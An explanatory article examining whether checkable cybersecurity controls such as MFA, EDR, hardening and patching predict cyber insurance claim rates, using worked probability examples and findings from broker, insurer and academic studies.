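# Do checkable process controls predict incident rates in systems that cannot be inspected from outside?

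## Process controls, outcomes and what it means for one to predict the other

A process control is a practice or safeguard whose presence an outsider can check, such as a rule about logins, a tested backup or a written plan for emergencies. Insurers, regulators and corporate buyers rely on process controls to judge an organisation or machine that they cannot examine from the inside. They assume that whoever has the controls will later suffer less harm, which is an empirical claim that could be false. Cyber insurance is one of the better places to test it, because insurers and brokers hold records of both the controls that firms report and the losses that follow.

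An insurer pricing cyberattack cover for a manufacturer will never see most of the manufacturer's network. Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025) write in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* that underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and on what terms, usually work from the firm's industry, size and revenue, and its answers to a security survey. They doubt those answers because companies tend to approve IT budgets as a whole, so few respondents can say what theirs spends on IT security, and because some applicants have reasons to answer less than truthfully. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a plan for insuring AI agents, add that a questionnaire captures only one moment in the year. Insurers now also run automated scans of whatever the firm exposes to the internet, and they assess large clients more closely.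 This partial view affects premiums, and according to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers routinely take up to 25% off for a firm that can demonstrate excellent security.

### Terms

To the underwriter, the manufacturer is an opaque system, meaning an organisation or machine whose inner workings the assessor cannot examine well enough to judge its safety directly. The manufacturer's rule that staff must confirm each login on a phone is a process control. An outcome is the harm itself, such as a ransomware attack that stops the production line for a week. People count outcomes as incidents, insurance claims, injuries or money lost.

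Process-based assurance is a judgement that a system is safe enough, based on how people built it and how they run it. The underwriter makes this kind of judgement if they accept the manufacturer because its controls look sound. Outcome assessment is based on measured behaviour or losses, in tests or in use. Examples include an underwriter reviewing the manufacturer's insurance claims for the past five years and a tester counting how often an AI system fails at realistic tasks.

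Many assessors examine both process and outcomes, but few check how the two relate. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure in which outside experts examine both how a team built an AI system and what the system produces. They treat it as widely accepted that design and governance shape later behaviour, and do not try to establish that good process causes good outcomes. They note that a rigorous test would need long studies across several fields.

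Most of the evidence from cyber insurance concerns a few controls. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software monitors computers for signs of an attack and can block it. Backups let a firm restore data that an attacker has locked or destroyed, and logging records activity on the network. Patching fixes known flaws in software, and hardening replaces weak default settings with secure ones.

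Insurers split losses into frequency and severity. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines claims frequency as the number of claims per policy, which over a year is close to the share of insured organisations that file a claim, because few file twice. Severity is the size of the loss from an incident, which insurers usually report as an average. Multiplying the two gives the expected yearly cost of a policy. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that the insurer Coalition had a frequency of 1.54% and an average loss of $116,000 in 2025. That works out to about $1,790 in claims per policy, before any recoveries or deductibles. A control can reduce either number. A backup doesn't keep attackers out, so its benefit should appear in severity, and a study that counts only incidents will miss it.

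### How often incidents happen

Any claim about prediction depends on the base rate, or how common incidents are before anyone looks at controls. Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* summarises an interview with Daniel Woods, a security researcher at Coalition, who found about 1,500 incidents a year among 100,000 customers, or 1.5%. The rate has been fairly steady, as Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) gives 1.48% for 2024, close to the 2025 figure.

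These are counts of claims, and some incidents never become claims. Coalition counts an incident only if a policyholder reported it and it led to a loss. Woods gives the example of a customer who clicks on a phishing link, contains the infection and tells nobody. The rate also varies widely by kind of firm. In 2025, according to Risk & Insurance, it was 1.21% for Coalition's customers with less than $25 million in revenue and 5.72% for those with more than $100 million. Still, 1.5% is a reasonable working figure for a broad mix of mostly small businesses.

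### The ratio, worked through

The simplest way to compare firms that have a control with firms that lack it is a ratio of conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, here the chance of an incident given that the firm does or does not have the control:

ratio = P(incident, given no control) ÷ P(incident, given the control)

The broker Marsh McLennan calls this number signal strength. A value of 1 means the two groups fare equally, and a value above 1 means firms with the control fare better. Some researchers invert the ratio, so that a value below 1 means firms with the control fare better.

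Take 100,000 firms with 1,500 incidents a year, and suppose that no firm has more than one. Half the firms have some control. Let the ratio be 1.44, the figure in Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* for firms that require MFA across the board. If the incident rate with the control is p, the rate without it is 1.44p, and the two groups together must produce the 1,500 incidents:

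50,000 × p + 50,000 × 1.44p = 1,500

That makes p about 1.23%, and the rate without the control about 1.77%.

| | Firms | Incidents | Incident rate | Firms with no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 50,000 | 615 | 1.23% | 49,385 |
| Without the control | 50,000 | 885 | 1.77% | 49,115 |
| All firms | 100,000 | 1,500 | 1.50% | 98,500 |

The group without the control has 270 more incidents, which is a large difference to an insurer, but over 98% of the firms in that group have no incidents during the year.

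Both descriptions are correct, but a ratio alone conveys only the first. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020), a guide for medical researchers, points out that risks of 0.2% and 0.1% have the same ratio as risks of 90% and 45%. For a given ratio, the gap in percentage points depends on the base rate. Among Marsh McLennan's clients, 9.6% had an incident in the year studied. At that rate, a ratio of 1.44 would separate the two halves by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with about half a point in the table.

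Many studies report an odds ratio instead. Odds compare the number of firms that had an incident with the number that did not, so the odds are 885 to 49,115 without the control and 615 to 49,385 with it. The odds ratio is therefore about 1.45, almost the same as the ratio of probabilities. The two are close because incidents are rare, so dividing by the firms that had no incident gives nearly the same result as dividing by all firms. *Key Measures in Epidemiology* puts the limit at risks of about 10%. Above that, the odds ratio becomes noticeably larger than the ratio of probabilities. For risks of 90% and 45%, the ratio of probabilities is 2 and the odds ratio is 11. Researchers accept this because an odds ratio also works in studies that start with firms that had incidents and look backwards, where the ratio of probabilities cannot be calculated.

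### Ranking, forecasting and causing

A control "predicts" incidents if it ranks groups of firms by risk, forecasts what will happen to one firm, or causes a reduction in incidents, depending on which meaning is intended. The table supports the ranking claim, gives very little support to the forecasting claim, and does not settle whether the control causes the reduction.

An insurer needs to rank firms by risk to set prices. If the average loss is $116,000 in both groups, a firm with the control costs about $1,430 a year in expected claims and a firm without it about $2,050. Expected claims are about 30% lower with the control, which is enough to cover a 25% discount. The insurer doesn't need to know which firms will have incidents or why the groups differ, as long as the difference is real and lasts. It does need a lot of firms, because among 1,000 split evenly between the groups, the same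 rates would produce about six incidents with the control and nine without, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

Factors other than controls also predict which firms are at higher risk. Coalition's largest customers by revenue file claims at nearly five times the rate of its smallest, so revenue separates firms by risk much better than the control in the example does. Revenue can be useful for predicting claims even though shrinking the company would not be a sensible way to avoid hackers.

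Forecasting which firms will have an incident is much harder. Suppose the underwriter predicts an incident at every firm that lacks the control, and none elsewhere. The prediction is right at 885 firms and wrong at 49,115, and it misses the 615 incidents at firms with the control. Across all firms, the underwriter is right about half the time. A colleague who predicted no incidents at all would be right 98.5% of the time, but that prediction would be useless because it would not identify any of the firms that will have an incident.

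Genetic tests have the same problem. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (Jakobsdottir, Gorin and colleagues, 2009) found that many gene variants whose association with a disease is too consistent to be due to chance are still poor at predicting who will get it. The paper used the area under the curve, which is the probability that a test gives a higher risk score to a random person who gets the disease than to a random person who does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. A yes-or-no marker with an odds ratio of 1.5 scores about 0.54 (the control in the table scores about 0.55). Even with an odds ratio of 10, a marker that identifies 80% of the cases wrongly flags 29% of healthy people.

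The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. Jakobsdottir and colleagues used three gene variants to build a fairly good test for a common eye disease, with a score of 0.79. In an age group where 1.5% of people have the disease, the same as Coalition's base rate, only 3% of the people the test marks as high risk have it. A much stronger control than MFA would have the same problem. If the ratio in the example were 5 instead of 1.44, there would be 250 incidents among firms with the control and 1,250 among firms without it, and 97.5% of the firms without it would still have no incident that year.

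A firm that has the control can still suffer a serious incident. Chubb describes a small or mid-sized client whose EDR tool largely stopped a gang from encrypting its computers. But the gang still copied the health information and Social Security numbers of over 4 million people, and the insurer paid $4.7 million.

More information does help. Guo and colleagues gave their models more than 500 facts about each firm, and the models could identify with reasonable accuracy which types of incident a firm had suffered, though not how many incidents. Some of the useful facts were measures of the firm's customer reviews. Reviews may reflect how well a firm is run, but deleting the bad ones would not prevent an attack.

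*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) distinguishes prediction, which maps some features of the world to others, from counterfactual prediction, which concerns what would have happened had the world been different. Saying that the control causes the reduction in incidents is a counterfactual claim, because it means the same firms would have had more incidents without the control. Nobody observes the same firms both with and without the control in the same year, so the claim needs more support than a comparison between firms that have the control and firms that don't.

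The table is compatible with a control that does nothing. Suppose half of the firms are well run, with an incident rate of 1%, and half are badly run, with a rate of 2%. Suppose also that 77% of the well-run firms have the useless control, and 23% of the badly run firms do. The firms with the control are then 38,500 well-run firms with 385 incidents and 11,500 badly run firms with 230, for a total of 615 incidents. The firms without it are 11,500 well-run firms with 115 incidents and 38,500 badly run firms with 770, for a total of 885. These results match every figure in the table.

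Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here good management, affects both the control and the outcome and so creates a link between them. It arises here through selection, meaning that organisations that were already safer, or already at greater risk, tend to adopt the control. Selection can also hide a real benefit, because a good control may look useless if firms buy it mainly after an attack or because they know they are targets.

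Whether the link is causal matters most to someone who wants to reduce incidents. Suppose a regulator made the control compulsory for all 100,000 firms. If it works as well for the new adopters as the table suggests, incidents would fall from 1,500 to about 1,230. If it is only a mark of good management, there would still be 1,500 incidents, and 50,000 firms would have paid for a control that didn't prevent any. An insurer could keep using such a mark to set premiums for a while, but the discount would give badly run firms a reason to buy the control. Once they had it as often as well-run firms did, firms with and without it would have the same incident rate, a ratio of 1.

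People who have studied such evidence interpret it in three ways. Some think checkable controls are associated with fewer losses reliably enough for an assessor to act on them. Others think a control's effect depends on how people configure, monitor and maintain it. Woods, in Team Cymru's account, makes this point by contrasting security controls with an injection that gives every patient the same dose. The most sceptical think organisations often adopt controls to look legitimate without building them into daily work, so an assessor can infer little from their presence.

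## The case for relying on checkable controls: what insurance claims show

Insurers already use controls to decide whom to cover. Ransomware attacks surged from 2019, and some firms found insurance almost impossible to buy. Specialists at Marsh McLennan identified 12 controls without which a client could lose its policy. These include multi-factor authentication, endpoint detection and response, tested backups, patching, hardening and logging, which insurers now treat as minimum requirements. Yet most insurers still struggle to judge how risky a client is, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026).

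The case for relying on controls anyway requires only that firms that answer "yes" on an insurer's questionnaire, or that look well maintained from the internet, file noticeably fewer claims than other firms, and that this difference appear in more than one data set. Brokers, insurers and security-rating companies have compared controls with claims several times since 2022, and most of their results support the practice.

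### Questionnaire answers matched to claims

Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a self-assessment with hundreds of questions to US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, in the 2023 study that also produced the ratio of 1.44 for MFA. It counted an event whenever a client made a claim or sent its insurer a notice of circumstance, a warning about something that could become a claim. Some of those notices never led to an insured loss.

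The analysts left out controls such as backups and incident planning, which they expected to limit the damage from incidents more than the number of incidents. They converted the remaining answers to yes or no, choosing a cut-off for multiple-choice questions. On one question about managing devices, for example, only "75% to 100%" counted as a yes. They then calculated the signal strength of each question separately, without accounting for the client's other controls.

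The table lists the ten questions with the highest signal strength. The last two columns can be calculated from the other figures and the share of all clients that had an event that year, which was 9.6%.

| Control | Signal strength | Clients with it | Event rate with it | Event rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce and reapply secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45.3% |
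| Privileged access management: limits on administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Advanced endpoint security, an early form of EDR | 2.23 | 82% | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| Logging: a monitoring centre with basic alerts | 2.19 | 88% | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| Patching: a target of 7 days for high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| Training: fake phishing emails sent to staff at least yearly | 1.76 | 89% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
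| Network intrusion detection or prevention | 1.67 | 88% | 8.9% | 14.8% |
| Patching: a target of 7 days for critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| Email filtering: attachments tested in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Logging: a monitoring centre with 24-hour staffing and other advanced features | 1.56 | 85% | 8.9% | 13.8% |

An underwriter can collect all of these answers with a form, and even the smallest gap in the table is more than four percentage points. But the table shows only the highest scores from a much longer list, so some are probably high partly by luck.

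Some of the results are odd. A one-week target for patching critical flaws is a weaker signal than the same target for high-severity flaws, which are less serious. Perhaps only a well-staffed IT department sets such a tight target for the lesser flaws, in which case the answer identifies firms that are good at security in general. The two logging questions are harder to explain. The second covers everything in the first and more, but its score is lower. If the same clients answered both questions, the few that had only the basic version must have had almost no events, which would make them safer than clients with the full version. That looks more like noise or careless answering than a fact about monitoring.

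Testing one control at a time also mixes their effects together. Aon's *Tackling Ransomware* (2025), a study by another large broker, found that a firm missing one or two essential controls is likely to be missing others, so the score for hardening partly reflects the other controls that firms without it lacked. For this reason, Marsh McLennan warns readers not to multiply the scores. Multiplying all ten would make a firm with none of the controls seem nearly 2,000 times as likely to have an event as a firm with all of them. A firm therefore can't use the separate scores to work out how much each control would add to the ones it already has.

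### The 4% of firms without hardening

The score for hardening is nearly double the next highest, and Marsh McLennan concludes that hardening is the most effective control it studied "by a wide margin". But 96% of clients had it, so the score depends on what happened to the other 4%. Marsh McLennan doesn't report the number of clients or a margin of error for any score.

Suppose there were 500 clients, 480 with hardening and 20 without. To produce the published figures, about 39 of the 480 and 9 of the 20 must have had an event. If the 9 had been 6, the score would be 3.7, and if it had been 12, the score would be 7.4. With 9, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 9.8, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. For privileged access management, the same 500 clients would give an interval of 1.4 to 6.2. These intervals overlap too much for anyone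 to be confident about which control belongs at the top.

Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole result. If hardening made no difference, about 2 of the 20 clients should have had an event, and the chance of 9 or more would be less than 1 in 20,000, which would be surprising even after a search through hundreds of questions. Lower scores are easier to get by chance, because with only 20 clients on one side of the comparison, a useless control would score above 2 about one time in eight. With 5,000 clients in the study, the interval for hardening would narrow to between 4.7 and 6.7, well above the score of every other control in the table.

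The breakdown by industry gives another reason for caution, though four industries are too few to prove much. Almost every client had hardening, so it cannot account for large differences between industries. Retailers and professional firms had the lowest adoption among the four industries listed, at 93%, but their event rates were below average, at 8.5% and 7.7%. In education, 95% of clients had hardening and 18.8% had an event. Education did lag on other controls, with only 16% of its clients managing administrator rights on each computer, compared with 35% overall, and 63% having advanced endpoint security, compared with 82% overall.

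Asking about hardening also does little to sort an insurer's clients by risk. It identifies a small group at very high risk but leaves the other 96% undivided, while asking about privileged access management splits clients roughly one-third to two-thirds. So although hardening has almost twice the signal strength, its area under the curve (where guessing scores 0.5) is about 0.58, calculated from the published figures, compared with about 0.61 for privileged access management.

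Insurers make the problem worse by turning away some applicants that lack the required controls. Few such firms therefore appear in the claims data, and those that do may be unusual in other ways.

### What scans can see

A scan doesn't depend on what a client knows or is willing to admit, but it covers only internet-facing systems. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations, describes a choice between good data about part of a network and poor data about all of it.

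In 2022, Marsh McLennan tested the ratings of Bitsight, a company that scans organisations and scores their security. *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* matched the ratings to 12,000 organisations that had bought cyber insurance through the broker. Some appeared in several years, so the data covered almost 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021, with about 370 incidents, a rate of 2.35%. The analysts took each rating at the start of a year and counted the incidents that followed, so a firm that improved its security after an attack could not distort that year's result. In the questionnaire study, Marsh McLennan doesn't specify whether clients answered before or after their incidents.

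Firms rated between 700 and 750 were 1.1 times as likely to have an incident as firms rated above 750. The multiple was 1.5 for ratings of 650 to 700, 3.2 for 500 to 650, and 4.8 for 300 to 500. A steady rise like this is less likely to be due to chance than a single large gap between two groups.

The analysts compared the parts of the rating using the rank-biserial correlation. This is the chance that a random firm with an incident scored higher than a random firm without one, minus the chance that it scored lower. Zero means neither group tended to score higher, and −1 means every firm with an incident scored below every firm without one. The correlations for the overall rating and 13 of its components were negative, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Patching speed had the strongest correlation.

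The last component listed, "unsolicited communications", measures whether a firm's computers are contacting unusual services on other networks. Firms graded below A on it had 4.2 times the incident rate of firms graded A, one of the largest multiples in the study. The multiple is large but the correlation is weak, probably because few firms score below A, as with hardening.

SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* describes a similar test, which Marsh McLennan ran on a competitor's ratings. It covered about 12,000 organisations from 2019 to 2021, of which 3.1% had incidents. Seven factors still predicted incidents after the analysts widened their intervals to allow for testing many factors at once. The strongest was "endpoint security", which here means how up to date a firm's browsers and operating systems look from outside, followed by patching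 speed. SecurityScorecard calls the predictive power strong, but an interval that excludes zero shows only that a link exists.

The analysts also split the organisations by revenue. For one small group, they could not find a top factor and labelled the result "statistical noise". That group had 559 firms and an incident rate of 9.3%, or about 52 incidents, which is close to the imaginary sample of 500 clients with 48 events.

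Insurers have also looked for particular faults that a scan can detect. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports 2023 figures from Coalition showing that firms running software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim, and firms with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely. In the same year, At-Bay, another cyber insurer, found a claims frequency of 0.19% for firms running Microsoft Exchange, 0.14% for those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for those using Google's. The highest rate is nearly three times the lowest, but the difference is only 12 claims a year per 10,000 firms.

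More recent claims data link remote access to incidents. Many firms let staff connect remotely through a virtual private network (VPN), and a scan can often detect its login page. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) reports that Coalition's customers with an exposed VPN login page were three to four times as likely to have an incident as those without one. For exposed remote desktop software, the multiple was between three and eight. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reports that, among its own customers, firms running a VPN on their own equipment were nearly four times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as firms with a cloud VPN or none. The two insurers counted different outcomes, so their results are less alike than they appear, but both found a large difference,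 and they have different customers.

A review of 18 studies found that reducing the attack surface, the parts of a network that an attacker can reach, was consistently the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. Some of the studies used questionnaires, some used scans and some came from universities, and the agreement between these sources is the best argument for relying on controls. Both results also have a plausible technical explanation, since an attacker cannot exploit an unreachable service or a patched flaw.

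According to the review, the industry studies also often omit details of their methods and have not gone through academic peer review. Companies have little reason to publish evidence that their own products don't work. But the measures with the best results are mostly routine maintenance that an IT team can do using free public guidance, and commercial bias would more likely have favoured paid products.

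Scans also can't fully cover many small firms, because nobody has a reliable list of which internet addresses belong to them. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, got around this by crawling firms' websites and recording which technologies they used. They report that a model based on this data estimates the likelihood of a data breach with high accuracy. Most of these technologies are not controls, so using them to predict breaches is more like using revenue than like checking whether a firm has a particular safeguard.

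### Large firms and rising attacks

The evidence for large firms is weaker. Aon counted "red flags", meaning missing controls that insurers regard as critical, and compared the count with ransomware claims from the second quarter of 2021 to the same quarter of 2024. Red flags became rarer both among insurers that mainly cover firms with less than $1 billion in revenue and among insurers that mainly cover larger firms. Ransomware claims fell by 40% relative to portfolio size for the insurers of smaller firms, but rose for the insurers of larger firms. Some controls therefore appeared to go with more attacks at the larger firms.

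Neither half of this result is strong evidence. Aon compared trends across the market without linking each firm's controls to its claims, and two trends can move together or apart over three years for many reasons. Aon acknowledges that following individual firms would be better, and that insurers of large firms see so few claims that the frequency varies widely. It also suggests that criminals tailor their attacks to large firms, and that one questionnaire rarely covers a large firm's whole network. SecurityScorecard did link ratings to incidents firm by firm, and it still identified a top factor, endpoint security, among 955 organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Size may weaken the relationship between controls and incidents, but there's no good evidence that it reverses it.

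Incidents can become more common even when controls work, because attacks can increase too. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more security tools and higher spending have not made businesses safer, because businesses are now twice as likely to have an incident as they were five years ago. Coalition sells monitoring along with its insurance, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Incidents would also double if attacks quadrupled and controls stopped half of them, and firms without the controls would then have more incidents than firms with them.

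At-Bay (2026) reports that 60% of the firms hit by Akira, the ransomware gang behind more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, had a leading EDR product. This figure doesn't show whether EDR helps, because At-Bay doesn't give the share of all its customers that had such a product. If 60% did, firms with and without one were equally likely to be victims. If 91% did, firms without one were almost seven times as likely to be victims. If only 40% did, firms with one were more likely to be victims.

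### How stable the rankings are

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (August 2025) announced a successor to the 2023 questionnaire study. Clients that regularly rehearsed their incident response were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event than those that didn't. Each additional 25% of computers covered by endpoint detection and response (EDR) was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach.

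These effects are small by the standards of the 2023 study. A 13% reduction corresponds to a signal strength of 1.15, lower than anything in the 2023 top ten. Going from no EDR to full coverage takes four steps, each with a 10% reduction, which compound to a 34% reduction, or a signal strength of about 1.5. The 2023 figure for advanced endpoint security was 2.23. The questions in the two studies are not identical, so the link may not have weakened, but a firm that used the 2023 figure to estimate its savings would have expected larger savings than these results suggest.

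The order has also changed. Hardening, EDR and logging are among the five strongest types of control in both years, but staff training and incident planning have replaced patching and privileged access management, which ranked second in 2023. The analysts excluded incident planning in 2023 because they assumed it mainly affects what happens after a breach. They now suggest that rehearsals lead firms to improve the rest of their security, but firms that rehearse may simply be more careful in general.

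Even the 2025 ranking is unclear. The release on Marsh's website lists incident planning fifth, behind hardening, EDR, logging and training. The copy that Marsh McLennan distributed through the news service Business Wire lists incident planning fourth and omits hardening, which led by a wide margin in 2023. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) lists incident planning first. The discrepancy may be a clerical error, but it matters to a buyer choosing between controls.

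Scan-based rankings also vary between studies and industries. Bitsight's overall rating ranked fifth in the 2022 study, behind four of its own components. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes an analysis by the same two companies of claims from November 2018 to June 2021, in which the overall rating ranked first and patching second. In SecurityScorecard's data, the top factor was a score for susceptibility to ransomware among manufacturers, the health of a firm's internet naming system among professional firms, and endpoint security in health care. The analysts say that small samples could explain much of this variation, though industries may also have different weaknesses.

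Product rankings depend on what attackers are doing that year. In At-Bay's 2025 rankings, firms with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as firms with no VPN detected. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* gives a multiple of 5.8 for SonicWall, another VPN maker, and notes that At-Bay adjusted for how common each product is. The Akira ransomware group then exploited SonicWall devices on a large scale, and by the end of 2025 SonicWall was the VPN that attackers targeted most among At-Bay's customers. Among email services, Google's had the lowest claims frequency for three years running, but that frequency more than tripled in the last of those years. An insurer could have relied on Google's ranking, but premiums based on the previous year's rate would have been far too low.

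Findings about broad categories, such as internet exposure and slow patching, have therefore been more consistent than the exact ranking of controls or the size of any one ratio. An insurer that combines many answers into a score can tolerate this instability, but the evidence is much weaker for a regulator who wants to make one control compulsory because it ranked first.

Yes-or-no questions also become less informative as more firms adopt the controls. According to Risk & Insurance, the share of clients with EDR rose from 82% to 91% between 2023 and 2025, which halved the share without it. The share that tests email attachments in isolation rose from 75% to 83%. The share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%, although the 2023 figure counted only targets of a week or less. Marsh McLennan concluded that simply having these controls no longer sets a firm apart.

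Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that firms did better if they set EDR to block attacks automatically, automated their patching and kept adjusting the rules that trigger alerts. Deciding what to patch by severity score alone was a weaker signal. About nine in ten clients now give the same answer when an underwriter asks whether they have EDR, so that question alone does little to distinguish between them.

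## The case for asking how a control is run, not whether it exists

When nine in ten firms give the same answer about EDR, an underwriter needs a different question to tell them apart. Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour think the yes-or-no answer was a poor guide anyway. Their review of 18 studies, *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, concluded that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. They therefore doubt that laws requiring specific controls would reduce risk.

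Both were working at Coalition by May 2024, when they presented the review to US insurance regulators. According to the minutes of that session, NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group Virtual Meeting* (2024), Coalition was trying to move away from checkbox application forms. The company therefore has some commercial interest in the conclusion.

### How the review compared 18 studies

Woods and Seymour looked for studies in universities, the insurance industry and the security industry. They found most of the academic work through earlier systematic reviews. Security companies publish too much marketing material for anyone to search it all, so for that industry they relied on opportunistic searches and asked a handful of practitioners. A study qualified if it covered real systems facing real attackers, tested security controls or procedures, and measured an outcome that mattered to the whole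 organisation. The last condition excluded, for example, tests of whether antivirus software recognises a particular strain of malware. Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry and seven from universities.

The condition about real systems excludes a kind of study that can make controls look almost perfect. In one such study, researchers invented four companies and drew 200 known software flaws at random, 137 of which could have affected the companies. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that sets out basic controls, fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137. But the researchers assumed the companies installed patches promptly, which real companies often fail to do.

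Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables from the 18 studies, each with a number describing its relationship to the outcome. These numbers were not directly comparable because the studies used different statistics and definitions, so Woods and Seymour grouped similar variables and looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top. Reducing the attack surface came first by this method, and fast patching second.

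Their conclusion about implementation is an interpretation of that ranking. Patching speed depends on how quickly administrators respond, and the attack surface depends on how carefully they configure the network. Firms can't buy either off the shelf, and the review found little evidence for off-the-shelf products. But the review doesn't systematically compare well-run and badly run versions of each control, which would be a more direct test.

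One of the 18 studies even suggests that a simple checklist works fairly well. It asked firms which security controls they had and whether they had suffered an attack in the past year. Implementing six easy controls, including two-factor authentication, endpoint detection and response, and a strong password policy, was associated with a drop from 80% to 42% in the share of firms reporting an attack. Both the controls and the attacks were self-reported, and careful firms may differ in other ways. Still, the gap is bigger than many of the more detailed measures produced. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

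Woods and Seymour acknowledge several weaknesses. Most of the studies can show only that a control and an outcome are correlated. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, so there is less evidence about internal controls than about internet-facing systems, and a control may rank low only because few people have studied it. Attackers may also change their methods. The same label can also cover different practices. "Hardening" was one broad question in Marsh McLennan's study, while academic researchers examined particular steps such as closing ports or disabling file-sharing software. Such broad labels make the ranking less useful as a guide for firms, but they also support the case against yes-or-no questions, because two firms can truthfully say they have hardened their systems after doing different things.

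### Why MFA looks better on accounts than in firms

The best evidence for asking how a control is run, not just whether it exists, comes from multi-factor authentication (MFA), which appears extremely effective in studies of accounts but only slightly effective in studies of organisations.

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a study by Microsoft employees, examined Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists read the logs for a sample of logins and decided whether an attacker had got in. They confirmed 15,195 compromised accounts without multifactor authentication and 1,525 with it.

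Those counts cover only the accounts that specialists reviewed. To estimate the total, the researchers took random samples of all accounts and worked out what fraction of compromises the reviews had caught. It was about 0.2% for accounts without MFA and 2.6% for accounts with it. Dividing the confirmed counts by these fractions gave compromise rates of 1.0071% without MFA and 0.0079% with it. The reduction in risk is therefore:

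1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071) = 99.2%

That is a signal strength of about 127 on Marsh McLennan's scale. Much of that figure depends on the scaling. The two groups of accounts were of similar size, judging by the published estimates, so the reduction would be about 90% based on the confirmed counts alone.

A second test avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 MFA-protected accounts whose passwords had leaked and where attackers had definitely tried to use them. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attempts. It failed 1.66% of the time when the second factor was a text message and just under 1% when it was Microsoft's app.

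In Google's study of consumer accounts, device-based MFA stopped a smaller share of attacks when the attacker had picked a specific target. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that it stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Meyer and colleagues, citing the same study, give 96% for bulk phishing.

Marsh McLennan, by contrast, compared whole organisations. For its 2023 study, it asked clients three questions about where they required MFA, then looked at those that answered yes to all three.

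| Where the client requires MFA | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| All remote logins to the corporate network | 1.25 |
| All administrator accounts, wherever the user is | 0.85 |
| The most critical or sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA helps only when a firm applies it broadly. It describes the score of 0.85 for administrator MFA as no discernible effect, although taken literally the score means that clients with this protection had more incidents than clients without it. MFA is unlikely to attract attackers, so the result may be due to chance, or firms that already faced more attacks may have been quicker to protect their administrators.

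The case for broad coverage is also weaker than the table suggests. Suppose again that there were 500 clients and half met each condition. The 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 for the administrator question and from 0.8 to 2.5 for all three together, so neither result would be distinguishable from no effect. With 5,000 clients, the interval for all three would be 1.2 to 1.7, which would be decent evidence of a link.

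Woods and Seymour offer two explanations for the gap between Microsoft's result and Marsh McLennan's. Firms may lose some of the protection by rolling out MFA inconsistently. Marsh McLennan's clients may also be larger and face more skilled attackers, who can get around MFA, for example by hijacking a victim's phone number.

But a large gap would exist even if every firm ran MFA perfectly, because many incidents don't depend on a stolen login. Woods estimates, in Team Cymru's account, that about 60% of incidents among Coalition's customers are fund transfer fraud, in which someone tricks a person into sending money. Some of these frauds start with a hijacked mailbox, but others need only a convincing email. Suppose that attacks MFA can block cause 30.5% of all incidents, and that MFA blocks every one of them. The signal strength would be:

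1 ÷ (1 − 0.305) = 1.44

So a score of 1.44 is compatible with MFA that stops nearly all the attacks it is meant to stop. The difference between the two studies doesn't by itself show that firms implement MFA badly.

### How one uncovered login undoes the rest

Coverage also matters because a firm has many accounts and an attacker may need only one. Suppose a firm has 200 accounts, each with the risk Microsoft estimated for its five-month study, and the risks are independent. The chance that attackers compromise at least one account is about 87% if none has MFA, 1.6% if all do, and 11% if 190 do. In the last case, nearly nine-tenths of the risk comes from the ten accounts without MFA.

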